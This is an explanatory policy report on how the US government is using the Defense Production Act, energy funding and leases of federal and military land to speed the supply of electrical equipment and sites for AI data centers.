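A gas turbine for a new power plant easily fits this wording. A transformer at a substation that serves only a data center is more doubtful, because the substation delivers electricity to a consumer without adding to the supply. Chips and cooling equipment do not seem to qualify. If the broker Patrick Tarver is right that transformers are not really scarce, a rival buyer could also challenge the second finding by arguing that the developer did not need a priority order.

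### Who can issue the orders

Presidents delegate these powers to departments. Under a 2012 executive order, DOE could use the general defense power in section 101(a) for energy. The energy-supply power in section 101(c) belonged mainly to the Commerce Department, but DOE decided whether the goods were critical and essential. DOE therefore needed another department to act before it could use section 101(c) for a turbine or transformer.

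In March 2026, Trump issued an executive order that let the Department of Energy directly prioritize contracts for energy needs, according to *Trump's DPA Play* by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. The federation adds that officials could use Title I of the Defense Production Act to put domestic customers ahead of exports. Trump's better-known energy memoranda of April 2026 concern Title III, which lets the government pay for new production but does not move any buyer up the queue.

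In September Trump amended the delegations again. The secretaries of energy, commerce and the interior can now each use section 101 independently, as the local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). This may spare a developer some waiting for approvals, but two departments could also give priority ratings to competing buyers. If Energy and Interior disagree, they take the dispute first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body. Disputes that affect military operations or defense infrastructure must also go to the National Security Council.

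It is unclear whether any agency has issued a rated order for a commercial data center or the grid equipment that would serve one. The September order does not announce any particular allocation or project, and Wright's order to Sable Offshore concerned restarting a pipeline, not priority for equipment. Some rated orders may never be announced, because a rating can appear on an ordinary purchase order that only the buyer and supplier see. The military's routine ratings presumably cover some electrical equipment for its own buildings.

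### How long the Act will last

The Act is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress extended it from September 30 in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on September 2, after the Senate passed it 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

With three days left, Tom Cole, the chair of the House Appropriations Committee, proposed a bill to fund the government until March 19, 2027, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). Extending government funding does not automatically extend the Act, which had its own clause in the September law. H.R. 7688 would renew the Act for five years. In June, Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama also proposed a five-year renewal, as an addition to the yearly defense bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives'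 *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

Congress nearly always renews the Act eventually. The budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, one from October 1990 to August 1991 and one in October and November 2025. The latest renewals have been short. After the 2025 lapse, Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

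Another lapse would probably have effects similar to the one in 2025. Agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing unrated ones during that lapse, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They could arguably still place new rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. Suppliers that had delayed other customers kept their protection because Section 707 does not expire with the rest of the Act. A data center that already had a rated contract would therefore be in a much better position during a lapse than one still applying for a rating.

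### What a rating does to the queue

Suppose a factory makes 50 large transformers a year and has 125 on order. A new customer must wait two and a half years before the factory starts on its order. If an AI developer then obtains a rating for ten transformers and needs them at once, the factory spends the next 2.4 months making those ten. It still makes only 50 a year, so everyone already in the queue waits 2.4 months longer.

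The gains and losses are equal. Ten transformers each arrive two and a half years sooner, which saves 25 years of waiting in total, and the other 125 each arrive a fifth of a year later, which adds 25 years.

The required delivery date affects which customers are delayed. If the developer needs the transformers in 18 months, the factory can finish the first 65 on its list as planned, then make the ten in the rated order, and delay only the last 60.

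| Order for ten transformers | Last of the ten finished | Earlier orders delayed | Extra wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rating | after 2.7 years | none | none |
| Rated, needed at once | after 2.4 months | all 125 | 2.4 months |
| Rated, needed in 18 months | after 18 months | the last 60 | 2.4 months |

A real factory could not start on a rated order the next day. Most large transformers are custom designs, so engineers would first have to draw up plans and buy materials, and a rating does little to shorten the design work. A rating also helps less as more buyers get one. If five campuses each had a rating for ten transformers, they would take up a full year of the factory's output. The last campus could wait a year, and customers without a rating would wait an extra year. If every customer had the same rating, required delivery dates would decide whose transformers were built first.

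The customers moved back in the queue might include a utility replacing old or storm-damaged transformers, a hospital waiting for switchgear for a new wing, or another AI company. Pederson, of the electrical manufacturers' association, told Utility Dive in April that lead times for distribution transformers had improved somewhat but were still about twice their historical level. A delay of 2.4 months could be a serious problem for a utility that has lost its last spare, though only an inconvenience for one planning a new substation.

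A customer that loses its place can ask the responsible agency to help settle the conflict or apply for its own rating. A utility might have a stronger claim than a data center under section 101(c), because its transformers serve the whole grid. The agency would then have to decide which project the country needs sooner.

If the data center's transmission line is still years away, its transformers could sit in storage while a utility still needs them. The rules forbid buyers from using a priority rating to get goods before they need them. But that restriction works only if officials check when the rest of the project will be ready, because developers have a reason to give optimistic dates.

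### Factories abroad

An American rating does not bind a factory in another country. That is a serious limit for transformers, since Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply about 80% of American demand for power transformers in 2025. If the factory in the example were in South Korea or Mexico, the government could pressure the company's American subsidiary but could not order the factory to change its production schedule.

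Agreements with allies help a little. Canada has long worked with the United States on priority orders for defense. The Pentagon also has supply agreements with more than a dozen other governments, but most are not legally binding, and they are meant for defense purchases. A foreign government may be reluctant to delay its own utilities' orders for an American company's data center.

Gas turbines are a more promising case. GE Vernova builds its large turbines in Greenville, South Carolina, where a rating would apply, and it sells many of them abroad. By putting American buyers first, the government could get more turbines to American power plants even if output didn't rise. Foreign customers would wait longer, and their governments might respond by favoring their own buyers of equipment that the United States imports. Mitsubishi and Siemens Energy make their largest turbines mainly in Japan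 and Germany, where a rating would not apply.

### The Manhattan Project and the California gas order

Under an earlier wartime priority system, even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to compete with other urgent military work. In September 1942 its new head, Leslie Groves, wanted to use AAA, the highest rating. Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, at first resisted but then agreed that Groves could use it when necessary. The project's routine orders had a lower rating and did not get the second-highest, AA-1, until July 1944.

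A high priority rating also could not make up for a shortage of materials. The Manhattan Project needed huge amounts of metal for electromagnets at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but copper was scarce, so it borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to use instead. Data center developers may sometimes find substitutes too, such as several smaller turbines in place of a large one.

The second precedent is closer to the case of a commercial data center. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, gas suppliers threatened to stop deliveries to the utility Pacific Gas and Electric because they feared it could not pay them. On January 19, his last full day in office, President Bill Clinton used the Defense Production Act and a natural gas law to make the suppliers keep selling to the utility. President George W. Bush's administration extended the arrangement into early February.

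The California order shows that presidents of both parties were willing to use the Act for a private utility with mostly civilian customers. It is weaker evidence of what courts would allow, because it lasted less than three weeks and kept existing deliveries going in a crisis. An order for a new campus, by contrast, could delay other buyers for months so that one company could expand.

### Does a commercial AI campus count as national defense?

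The broad definition of national defense favors the government. It explicitly includes energy construction, which would cover a power plant built for a data center. For the data center itself, officials could argue that the armed forces and intelligence agencies use commercial AI models, and that a lead in AI is itself a military advantage. They could also call large data centers critical infrastructure, a term that covers systems whose loss would seriously harm national or economic security.

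The government has used the Act in hundreds of ways, some less related to defense than others, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, written for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. The Congressional Research Service's examples range from missile production to deliveries of baby formula. If baby formula can qualify, computing power that the military uses would seem to qualify easily.

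Critics see that history as the problem. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy through an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". An AI campus could be a clear example of this expansion, since most of its computing power might go to office software, advertising and consumer chatbots. The law's definition also covers infrastructure "protection and restoration", which describes existing facilities better than new ones. Moving a data center up the queue could also delay equipment for a utility that supplies a military base.

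The government's case would be strongest if it tied the rating to a particular defense contract. If the Pentagon bought an entire campus's computing power, a rating for the campus's transformers would look much like the ones the military uses every day. If it bought only a tenth, the rules would let the developer use the rating only for the equipment needed to fulfill that contract. The developer could reply that a substation cannot be built one-tenth at a time. That argument has some merit for the first transformers, but much less for the later stages of a campus that will mostly serve commercial customers.

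## Can the government get more equipment made?

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president pay companies to expand production of goods essential to national defense. A new transformer factory could shorten the wait for everyone, while a rated order only changes who gets a transformer first. But factories take years to build, and DOE has so far promised its Title III money mainly to coal plants, refineries and power lines.

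### From a presidential finding to a payment

Section 303 is the main power in Title III. Before using it, the president must personally make three findings, as the law firm Burr & Forman's *Unleashing the Defense Production Act to Boost Domestic Energy* explains:

- The item is essential to the national defense.
- American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without presidential action.
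- Purchases, purchase commitments or other Title III support are the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need.

An agency can then buy the item, promise to buy it later, subsidize its production or install machinery in a private factory. Sections 301 and 302 also allow loan guarantees and loans. The Congressional Research Service says that only businesses in the United States, Canada and, in some circumstances, Australia or the United Kingdom can receive Title III incentives. A South Korean company's transformer plant in Alabama should therefore qualify, but its plants in South Korea would not.

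Spending more than $50 million on one shortage under section 303 normally requires an act of Congress. The president can waive that rule during a national emergency, or after finding that the shortage would severely impair national defense. Presidents of both parties have done so. H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Act, would end both the waiver and the need for an act of Congress, and would require only written notice for spending above $100 million.

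Trump's recent Title III decisions might survive even if a court ended his 2025 energy emergency. He also found that the support was necessary to avert a severe shortage, which is a separate ground for the waiver. Burr & Forman argue that the decisions would lose their legal foundation without the emergency, but that may overstate the risk.

### Why a guaranteed buyer can get a factory built

A manufacturer considering a new factory has to guess demand years ahead. Suppose a transformer plant costs $300 million. Over its life it will earn $600 million after running costs if the AI boom lasts, but only $150 million if the boom collapses. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the expected profit is $75 million. But the company has a 50% chance of losing $150 million, and its board might refuse to take that risk.

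DOE could promise that if the market collapses, it will buy enough transformers to bring the plant's earnings up to $300 million. It could also offer a $150 million grant.

| Support | Company's profit if the boom lasts | Company's profit if demand collapses | What the government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | loss of $150 million | nothing |
| Purchase commitment | $300 million | zero | nothing if the boom lasts; the price of the transformers if it collapses |
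| Grant | $450 million | zero | $150 million in either case |

Both kinds of support remove the risk of a loss, but the purchase commitment costs the government nothing if private customers buy the whole output. If demand collapses, the government at least gets transformers for its money. DOE would still need enough funding from Congress to honor the commitment.

Turbine makers were slow to expand because they feared a bust, and this kind of promise addresses that fear. It works best for standard products, such as distribution transformers, which are easier to store and resell than large power transformers. Makers design most large power transformers for a particular site, so a government that promised to buy "large transformers" in general could end up with units that few utilities can use.

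Manufacturers may not lack money or confidence now, since they have years of orders and some are already building American plants. Title III support could therefore pay for factories that companies would have built anyway. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners thinks the support could change outcomes for facilities that cannot otherwise get affordable capital, according to *Trump invokes war powers to juice fossil energy, grid* (Northey and Marshall, 2026). Small parts suppliers are more likely to be in that position than multinationals with full order books.

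### The determinations of April 2026

On April 20, 2026, Trump signed five determinations under section 303 and directed the energy secretary to carry them out.

| Determination | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Grid infrastructure | Transformers, power lines, substations, high-voltage circuit breakers, electrical core steel, and related raw materials and manufacturing tools |
| Large-scale energy infrastructure | Engineering, site purchase and preparation, permitting, early-stage financing and manufacturing capacity |
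| Natural gas | Pipelines, processing plants, storage, and plants that liquefy gas |
| Coal and baseload power | Mining, rail and barge transport, terminals, and work to extend the lives of power plants |
| Petroleum | Exploration, production, pipelines, refining, storage and marine terminals |

The grid determination matters most for the equipment that data centers are waiting for. In *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump called the country's capacity to produce large grid equipment "dangerously limited". The grid determination does not list gas turbines. DOE might be able to support a turbine factory under the determination on large-scale energy infrastructure, which includes "domestic manufacturing capacity". The Federation of American Scientists describes that determination as an apparent catch-all for other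 projects the administration wants to support.

Because the list includes permitting, DOE can help pay for the work of obtaining permits, but projects still need them. In the lawyer Pablo Carrillo's reading, none of the determinations waives permitting, siting or environmental rules (Carrillo (2026), in *President Trump Invokes DPA Title III For Fossil Fuel And Grid Expansion*). He also doubts that money can do much to speed up large projects waiting on permits, supplies and construction.

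In the coal determination, too, Trump cited AI's future electricity needs as one reason to support coal plants, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy*.

### Where the $1 billion is going

The determinations included no funding. A White House official told Northey and Marshall that DOE needed the determinations to spend money from the July 2025 budget law, in which Republicans had set aside $1 billion for the Defense Production Act, available until September 30, 2027. To comply with budget rules, lawmakers wrote no further instructions on how to use the money, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

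By late October 2026, the administration had announced plans for up to $892 million:

| Project | Maximum amount |
|---|---|
| Upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million |
| New transmission line in Alaska | $150 million |
| Oil refineries | $150 million |
| Coal export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million |
| Transmission upgrades in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million |
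| Constitution Pipeline, for gas from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million |

That would leave about $108 million. None of the announced projects is a factory for transformers, breakers or turbines. The coal upgrades don't address the equipment shortage, though they might ease a shortage of electricity.

The refinery money appears in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Alaskan line will connect cities and military bases. It will run 223 miles and cost about $418 million in total, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Alaska Railbelt Transmission Project* (2026).

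The project in Virginia and West Virginia is more relevant to data centers, and its official name includes "Large Load Growth". Utilities will replace wires on existing routes with higher-capacity ones and monitor line conditions live, which lets them carry more power when the weather is cool or windy. The Department of Energy expects these changes to add about 290 megawatts of capacity one to four years sooner than conventional upgrades would, according to its *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026). Many single AI campuses now plan to use more than that, but $50 million is a modest price for it, and the time saved is large compared with what a new factory could offer over the same period.

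Critics object to the choice of projects. Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called the April determinations an "unprecedented abuse" of the Act to promote favored fossil fuel projects. Roll Call reported that Republican candidates in competitive races joined officials at some of the October announcements, weeks before the midterm elections. Energy Secretary Chris Wright defends the coal spending as a way to strengthen energy security and supply chains.

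### Funds for transformers and the Pentagon's request

Congress also included $375 million in DOE's 2026 budget to strengthen the American supply chain for transformers and other grid components. According to the Federation of American Scientists, agencies can typically carry out the Defense Production Act only with money Congress has appropriated for it. DOE could spend the $375 million on supporting work such as analysis, or on ordinary grants that serve the same goals.

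On October 30, DOE invited companies to apply for $237 million in grid supply chain funding, which may come from that sum. Up to $50 million is for refurbishing and reusing equipment, and up to $187 million is for alternative materials and parts from American suppliers. Refurbishment could help fairly soon because repairing transformers doesn't require building a new factory. The effect on imports will probably be small, since DOE expects the program to keep in the country about $50 million a year that would otherwise go to foreign suppliers (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Over $230 Million Funding Opportunity to Strengthen America's Grid*, 2026).

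The largest possible source of money is the Pentagon, which manages the Defense Production Act Fund. It asked for $30.4 billion for the Act in fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026 and more than double the total Congress has appropriated since 2020. The biggest items the Congressional Research Service lists are $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. Some of the money could later go to DOE for the grid, but electrical equipment is not the request's main purpose.

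Congress had not approved the request by early December 2026. About $30 billion of it depended on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense spending subcommittee, said in November that Congress was "out of time" to decide on reconciliation, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Republican Senator Mike Rounds said he heard talk only of another stopgap until February or March, not of finishing the ordinary spending bills (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026). A stopgap generally continues existing funding levels, so a hundredfold increase this winter looks very unlikely.

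Loans are a more realistic way to pay for a large factory. Burr & Forman point to a DOE program with authority to lend $200 billion for energy infrastructure through 2028, and conclude that, in theory, funding is not a constraint. But a company has to repay a loan even if demand collapses, so a manufacturer worried about a collapse would find cheap credit less reassuring than a purchase commitment.

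### What the 2022 determinations produced

President Joe Biden tried something similar in June 2022, when he signed five determinations covering transformers and other grid components, solar panels, heat pumps, insulation, and equipment for making and using hydrogen. Two months later, Congress provided $500 million for the Defense Production Act through the Inflation Reduction Act.

DOE used its share mainly for heat pumps, including $169 million for nine manufacturing projects in November 2023. It does not appear to have made any Title III award for transformers. The 2022 determination did not end the shortage, but hardly any money went to the problem, so it did not really test whether Title III could help. The same could easily happen with Trump's grid determination if DOE spends the remaining $108 million on other things.

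### How soon a new factory could help

Title III can do little for data centers that developers want to open in the next two or three years, except perhaps by helping existing factories add production lines, because new transformer plants take too long to build. Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant, announced in February 2024, will have taken about three years to reach first production. Hitachi Energy is allowing two to three years for its Virginia plant, which it announced in September 2025. If DOE funded a similar plant in early 2027, the first transformers would probably appear around 2030. A customer who ordered one today, with the average wait of 128 weeks, would receive it sooner, in mid-2029.

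The new plant would also need grain-oriented electrical steel for its transformer cores. The crystals in this steel are aligned so that it carries a magnetic field with little energy loss. Cleveland-Cliffs was the only US producer in 2025. Transformer makers can import the steel or finished cores, but tariffs raise the price. The grid determination covers core steel, so DOE could help pay for more capacity to make it. That might achieve more than funding another transformer plant that would compete for the same steel.

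Such investments can fall through even when transformers are scarce and public money is available. In 2024 Cleveland-Cliffs announced a $150 million factory for distribution transformers in Weirton, West Virginia, with a $50 million loan from the state. The company dropped the plan in 2025.

Factories also need workers who can wind and insulate large coils, much of it by hand, and a new plant cannot reach full output until it has trained them. H.R. 7688 would let agencies spend some Title III money on recruiting and training workers for the projects they support.

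### The order against foreign equipment

DOE is trying to increase the supply of equipment, but another of Trump's orders could reduce it. In Executive Order 14421 of August 26, 2026, he declared a national emergency and moved to block some foreign-made equipment from the grid (Walton 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*).

The security case is about sabotage and supply. Modern grid equipment often contains software and communication links, and a foreign government with hidden access could use them to cause a blackout. A foreign government could also stop exports of spare parts during a conflict. In the April grid determination, Trump wrote that "overreliance on imported equipment" left the country vulnerable in a war or disaster. SAFE, a group that campaigns on energy security, also says that dependence on foreign suppliers endangers civilian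 infrastructure and military readiness.

Federal officials have had these concerns since at least 2019, when they diverted a Chinese-made transformer from the port of Houston to a national laboratory for inspection. They never published what they found. Trump issued a similar order in May 2020, and Biden suspended it on his first day in office.

Equipment manufacturers told Walton that they need more clarity, especially about software and digital products whose country of origin can be hard to determine. POWER Magazine's commentary *Executive Order 14421* (2026) adds that the grid depends heavily on foreign equipment, much of it Chinese, and that much depends on how DOE carries out the order.

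A narrow ban on Chinese transformers might add little to the wait for the largest units, because many of those come from South Korea, Mexico and Europe. A ban on any equipment with Chinese parts could cause far longer delays, because manufacturers elsewhere would have to trace their components and perhaps redesign products. Utilities may also postpone purchases while the rules are unclear, to avoid buying something that DOE later prohibits. DOE could limit the delays by starting with equipment that outsiders can control remotely and phasing in other restrictions as American factories open.

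## Can data centers be built on federal and military land?

Federal agencies can lease land to private data center developers, and since 2025 they have offered more than 50,000 acres. Many more projects have been announced than built, and as of early December 2026, none of the commercial AI data centers planned under these programs appears to be operating.

A developer building on federal land doesn't have to find a willing seller and often doesn't need a county zoning vote. But the developer still needs electricity, water, air permits and equipment, and for a large campus these usually take longer to get than land.

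### Who can lease the land

For military land, the main power is section 2667 of title 10 of the US Code. It lets the Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries lease out property that they do not need for now but want to keep. The services call a long commercial lease of this kind an enhanced use lease. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, the payments could go toward gyms and chapels on the base, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*

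A lease under section 2667 can run for more than five years only if the secretary finds that a longer term would promote the national defense or serve the public interest. Such a lease normally includes a clause letting the government revoke it at any time, but the secretary can omit the clause after making a similar finding. Banks would probably insist on that omission before lending billions of dollars for a building on leased land.

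The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE a broad power to lease property, and DOE has a narrower power to lease facilities it is closing or reconfiguring. Under the narrower power, the initial lease can last at most ten years, and environmental regulators must agree that the lease is safe. Ten years is short for a campus that may take five years to build, so the broader power looks like a better fit.

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management (BLM) controls about 245 million acres, mostly in the West. It can grant a right-of-way, which is permission to use public land for certain kinds of infrastructure, or a lease for other commercial uses. Whether a data center qualifies for a right-of-way is disputed.

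### From solicitation to signed lease

The Air Force's process is typical of the military leases:

1. The service chooses parcels and publishes a request for lease proposals. It may also hold a briefing for companies and let them tour the land.
2. Developers submit plans that cover financing, power, water and the effects on neighboring communities. The Air Force wants projects of at least 100 megawatts, though developers can build them in phases.
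3. The service selects a developer to negotiate with.
4. Once the developer's plans are detailed enough, the service carries out the environmental review that NEPA requires.
5. The two sides sign the lease, and the developer builds at its own expense.

The early steps can go quickly. The Air Force published its request on October 15, 2025, asked for offers by November 14 and planned to choose developers by January 12, 2026. But agencies tend to announce a project at the third step, when the developer has won only the right to negotiate, so news reports can make it sound much closer to construction than it is.

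### The executive orders of 2025

President Joe Biden started the current policy with Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each for frontier AI data centers and lease them through open competition. Developers had to meet labor and security conditions and add enough new clean power to match their data centers' needs. Biden wanted construction to begin by the start of 2026 and the data centers to run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

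Trump left Biden's order in force for six months, during which DOE published a list of 16 possible sites, including national laboratories and old uranium plants. On July 23, 2025, he revoked the order and issued Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

Trump's order dropped the clean power requirement and target dates in Biden's. It covers data centers that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand for AI, along with the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants that supply them, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025). Biden had mainly asked the Interior Department to find land for clean power, while Trump asked it to offer sites for data centers too. Trump also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for projects and the Environmental Protection Agency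 to speed up permits, and he included measures to shorten environmental review.

Neither president gave agencies any new power to lease land, so each lease still has to fit one of the existing statutes.

### Old uranium plants and nuclear sites

In July 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy narrowed its list of 16 sites to four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The four have since had very different results, and DOE's largest project is at a fifth site.

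That site is the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Pike County, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. DOE announced the project in March 2026. SB Energy, a company owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt campus there, and in August OpenAI agreed to become the main tenant (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). The chipmaker Nvidia is also a partner, and the partners expect construction to take six years (Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*).

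The Portsmouth project needs two leases, so a headline about a "lease" there could refer to either. SB Energy must lease the federal land from DOE, and OpenAI plans to lease data center space from SB Energy, according to Forster (2026) in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that DOE was still working in late August to complete and sign its leases at both Portsmouth and Paducah.

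The campus will also spread well beyond federal property. In May a company applied for a state permit to build on private land in the county (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). Applications to Ohio's environmental agency in October described six data center buildings and a large gas plant (Salley, 2026, *Beyond the PORTS Fence*). The private land gives the developer none of the legal advantages of a federal site.

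Power will be the hard part at Portsmouth. In the 1950s a group of utilities built two coal plants, with a combined capacity of just over two gigawatts, to supply the uranium plant. That full capacity is no longer available, and it would cover less than a quarter of the planned campus's demand anyway. Federal officials are promoting a $33 billion energy investment for the project, Steffen (2026) reported in October in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

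The plan for Paducah is smaller and more detailed. DOE invited offers in November 2025 and announced its choices in July 2026 in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The investment firm Brookfield will develop a 1.8-gigawatt campus on part of the site. The power company NextEra will build 2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. Private investors are to put in more than $100 billion, and DOE expects construction to finish in 2031.

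DOE says the project will have spare electricity for the regional grid. That is plausible most of the time, but the gas plants would exceed the campus's needs by only 0.2 gigawatts, less than a single large gas turbine can produce. If a turbine that size broke down while the campus was at full load, the campus would have to use its batteries and then draw on the grid. Kentucky's Public Service Commission must approve the contract for the campus's power, and it will presumably want to know who pays for that backup.

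At Savannah River, where the government made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons, officials offered ten tracts totaling 3,103 acres. In July 2026 DOE chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center and a power plant, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). In Idaho, DOE offered about 44,000 acres, by far the largest area, and asked for initial proposals by November 2025.

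DOE's plan for data centers at Oak Ridge has stalled. In October 2025, it promoted two tracts there to companies, of 95 and 150 acres. The larger one included part of a national historical park on the site of a wartime uranium plant. Companies sent in proposals by the December deadline, but DOE has turned them down for now. A spokesman, Ben Williams, told Pounds that the department would concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah, and gave no other reason. He did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later.

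DOE seems able to handle only a few of these deals at once. A developer that spent months preparing a bid for Oak Ridge got nothing from the work, which may make companies more cautious about the next solicitation.

### Air Force and Army bases

In October 2025 the Air Force offered land at five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey, Davis-Monthan in Arizona and Robins in Georgia. Leases can last up to 50 years. The parcels at Edwards total about 2,000 acres. The tenant must obtain all power and water "at its sole cost and expense," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*.

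The Air Force says the data centers will mainly serve commercial customers, and it neither requires nor guarantees any Air Force use. Locating a data center on a base would therefore do little to justify a Defense Production Act priority rating for its transformers.

In 2026 the Air Force also offered about 4,700 acres in 12 parcels at Joint Base Elmendorf-Richardson, Eielson Air Force Base and Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, according to its *DAF takes steps for potential Alaskan AI data centers*. It is unclear which developers, if any, the Air Force has chosen in either round.

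On March 26, 2026, the Army conditionally selected two companies to build data centers on its land, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data center company CyrusOne on about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army aimed for initial operations at Fort Bliss in fiscal year 2027, which ends in September 2027, and at Dugway in fiscal year 2029.

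The selections allowed exclusive negotiations, but the leases were not yet final. Fort Bliss would have to go from selection to a working data center in at most 18 months, including lease talks and environmental review. That could be feasible for a small first block, but not for a large campus that needed a new transmission line.

Each Army project will cost about $2 billion, according to 李 in *以土地换算力*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. The Paducah plan works out at about $55 million per megawatt, and at that rate $2 billion would pay for only about 36 megawatts. The Paducah total includes power plants and probably chips, so the Army projects may well be several times larger than 36 megawatts. Even so, they look small beside Paducah or Portsmouth, although they have ample land.

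The Army has since given power plants higher priority. In September it conditionally selected three developers to negotiate leases for power plants at six installations, according to Patel's *Army Selects Three Developers for Commercial Power Projects at Six Installations* (2026). On November 19 it offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, with proposals due on January 18, 2027. Companies can propose a power plant with or without a data center, but the Army will not consider a data center alone, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026).

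The terms of the November offer show what the Army wants in return for its land:

- The power plant must restore electricity to the base within an hour of a grid failure and keep it going for at least 14 days.
- Water use must be neutral or better overall. Developers should also avoid drawing on aquifers and look first to sources such as reused industrial water, as Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reported.
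- The Army's first preference is for hardened, isolated campuses that can handle Top Secret work. Its second is for large AI data centers in which cooling and other overheads add no more than 15% to the electricity the computers use.
- The developer must restore the land before the lease ends. The leases run for 25 years, with a possible extension.

These demands are reasonable for a base that has to keep working in a blackout. But they add cost, and the 25-year term is half what the Air Force offers. The best bidders may be companies that already hold orders for gas turbines.

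### Public land and the Boulder City approval

The Interior Department approved its first data center on public land in June 2026, near Boulder City, Nevada. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM) had granted a right-of-way there in 2023 for a solar farm. It amended the grant to let the developer, Townsite Solar 2, build an 80-acre data center with a substation, batteries and backup generators instead of the solar panels. BLM did not hold a public comment period or prepare a new environmental review, according to *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (Groetzinger 2026), published by the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group. Boulder City had already voted against allowing the project on city land.

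Environmental groups and residents appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, which reviews the department's decisions. On September 1 the board halted the project while it considers the appeal. It found the challengers "likely to succeed on the merits," according to *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026), a statement by the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups that brought the case. Milliken's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026) reported that a key factor was how much the project had changed between 2023 and 2026. Weeks later BLM asked for the approval to be set aside so it could reconsider the application. The dispute was still going on in December, according to KSBY's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026).

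BLM could fix the missing review by conducting one. Groetzinger's more basic objection is that a data center may not qualify for a right-of-way at all. The permitted uses listed in the Federal Land Policy and Management Act of 1976 include pipelines, roads, power generation and communications, but not data centers. BLM would probably have to rely on the list's final category, which covers other systems or facilities in the public interest. No court has applied that category to a project like this.

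The government could reply that AI computing is now as important to the public as the communications systems on the statute's list, and that a president has directed the department to accommodate it. This argument is reasonable as policy but weaker as a reading of the statute. Judges usually interpret a catch-all phrase in light of the items before it, and most of those items are networks that carry water, fuel, power, messages or people across the land, while a data center is a large building on one site.

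Section 302 of the same act offers a safer route. BLM already uses it to lease land for commercial purposes such as marinas and farms. The rules for these leases generally require public notice and rent at market value, and BLM often has to consider competing bids, so developers may prefer a right-of-way. But an appeals board might cancel a right-of-way, so a lease would be the better choice even if it took some months longer.

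Many more proposals are pending. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump orders BLM to find public land for data centers* (2026) reported in September that BLM had asked its state directors to list suitable land. Press reports that month said the proposals covered at least 17,600 acres in six states. Groetzinger counted at least 16 BLM applications besides Boulder City. The trade publication DCD found 35 data center-related developments in land records, 17 of them for data center campuses (*US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*).

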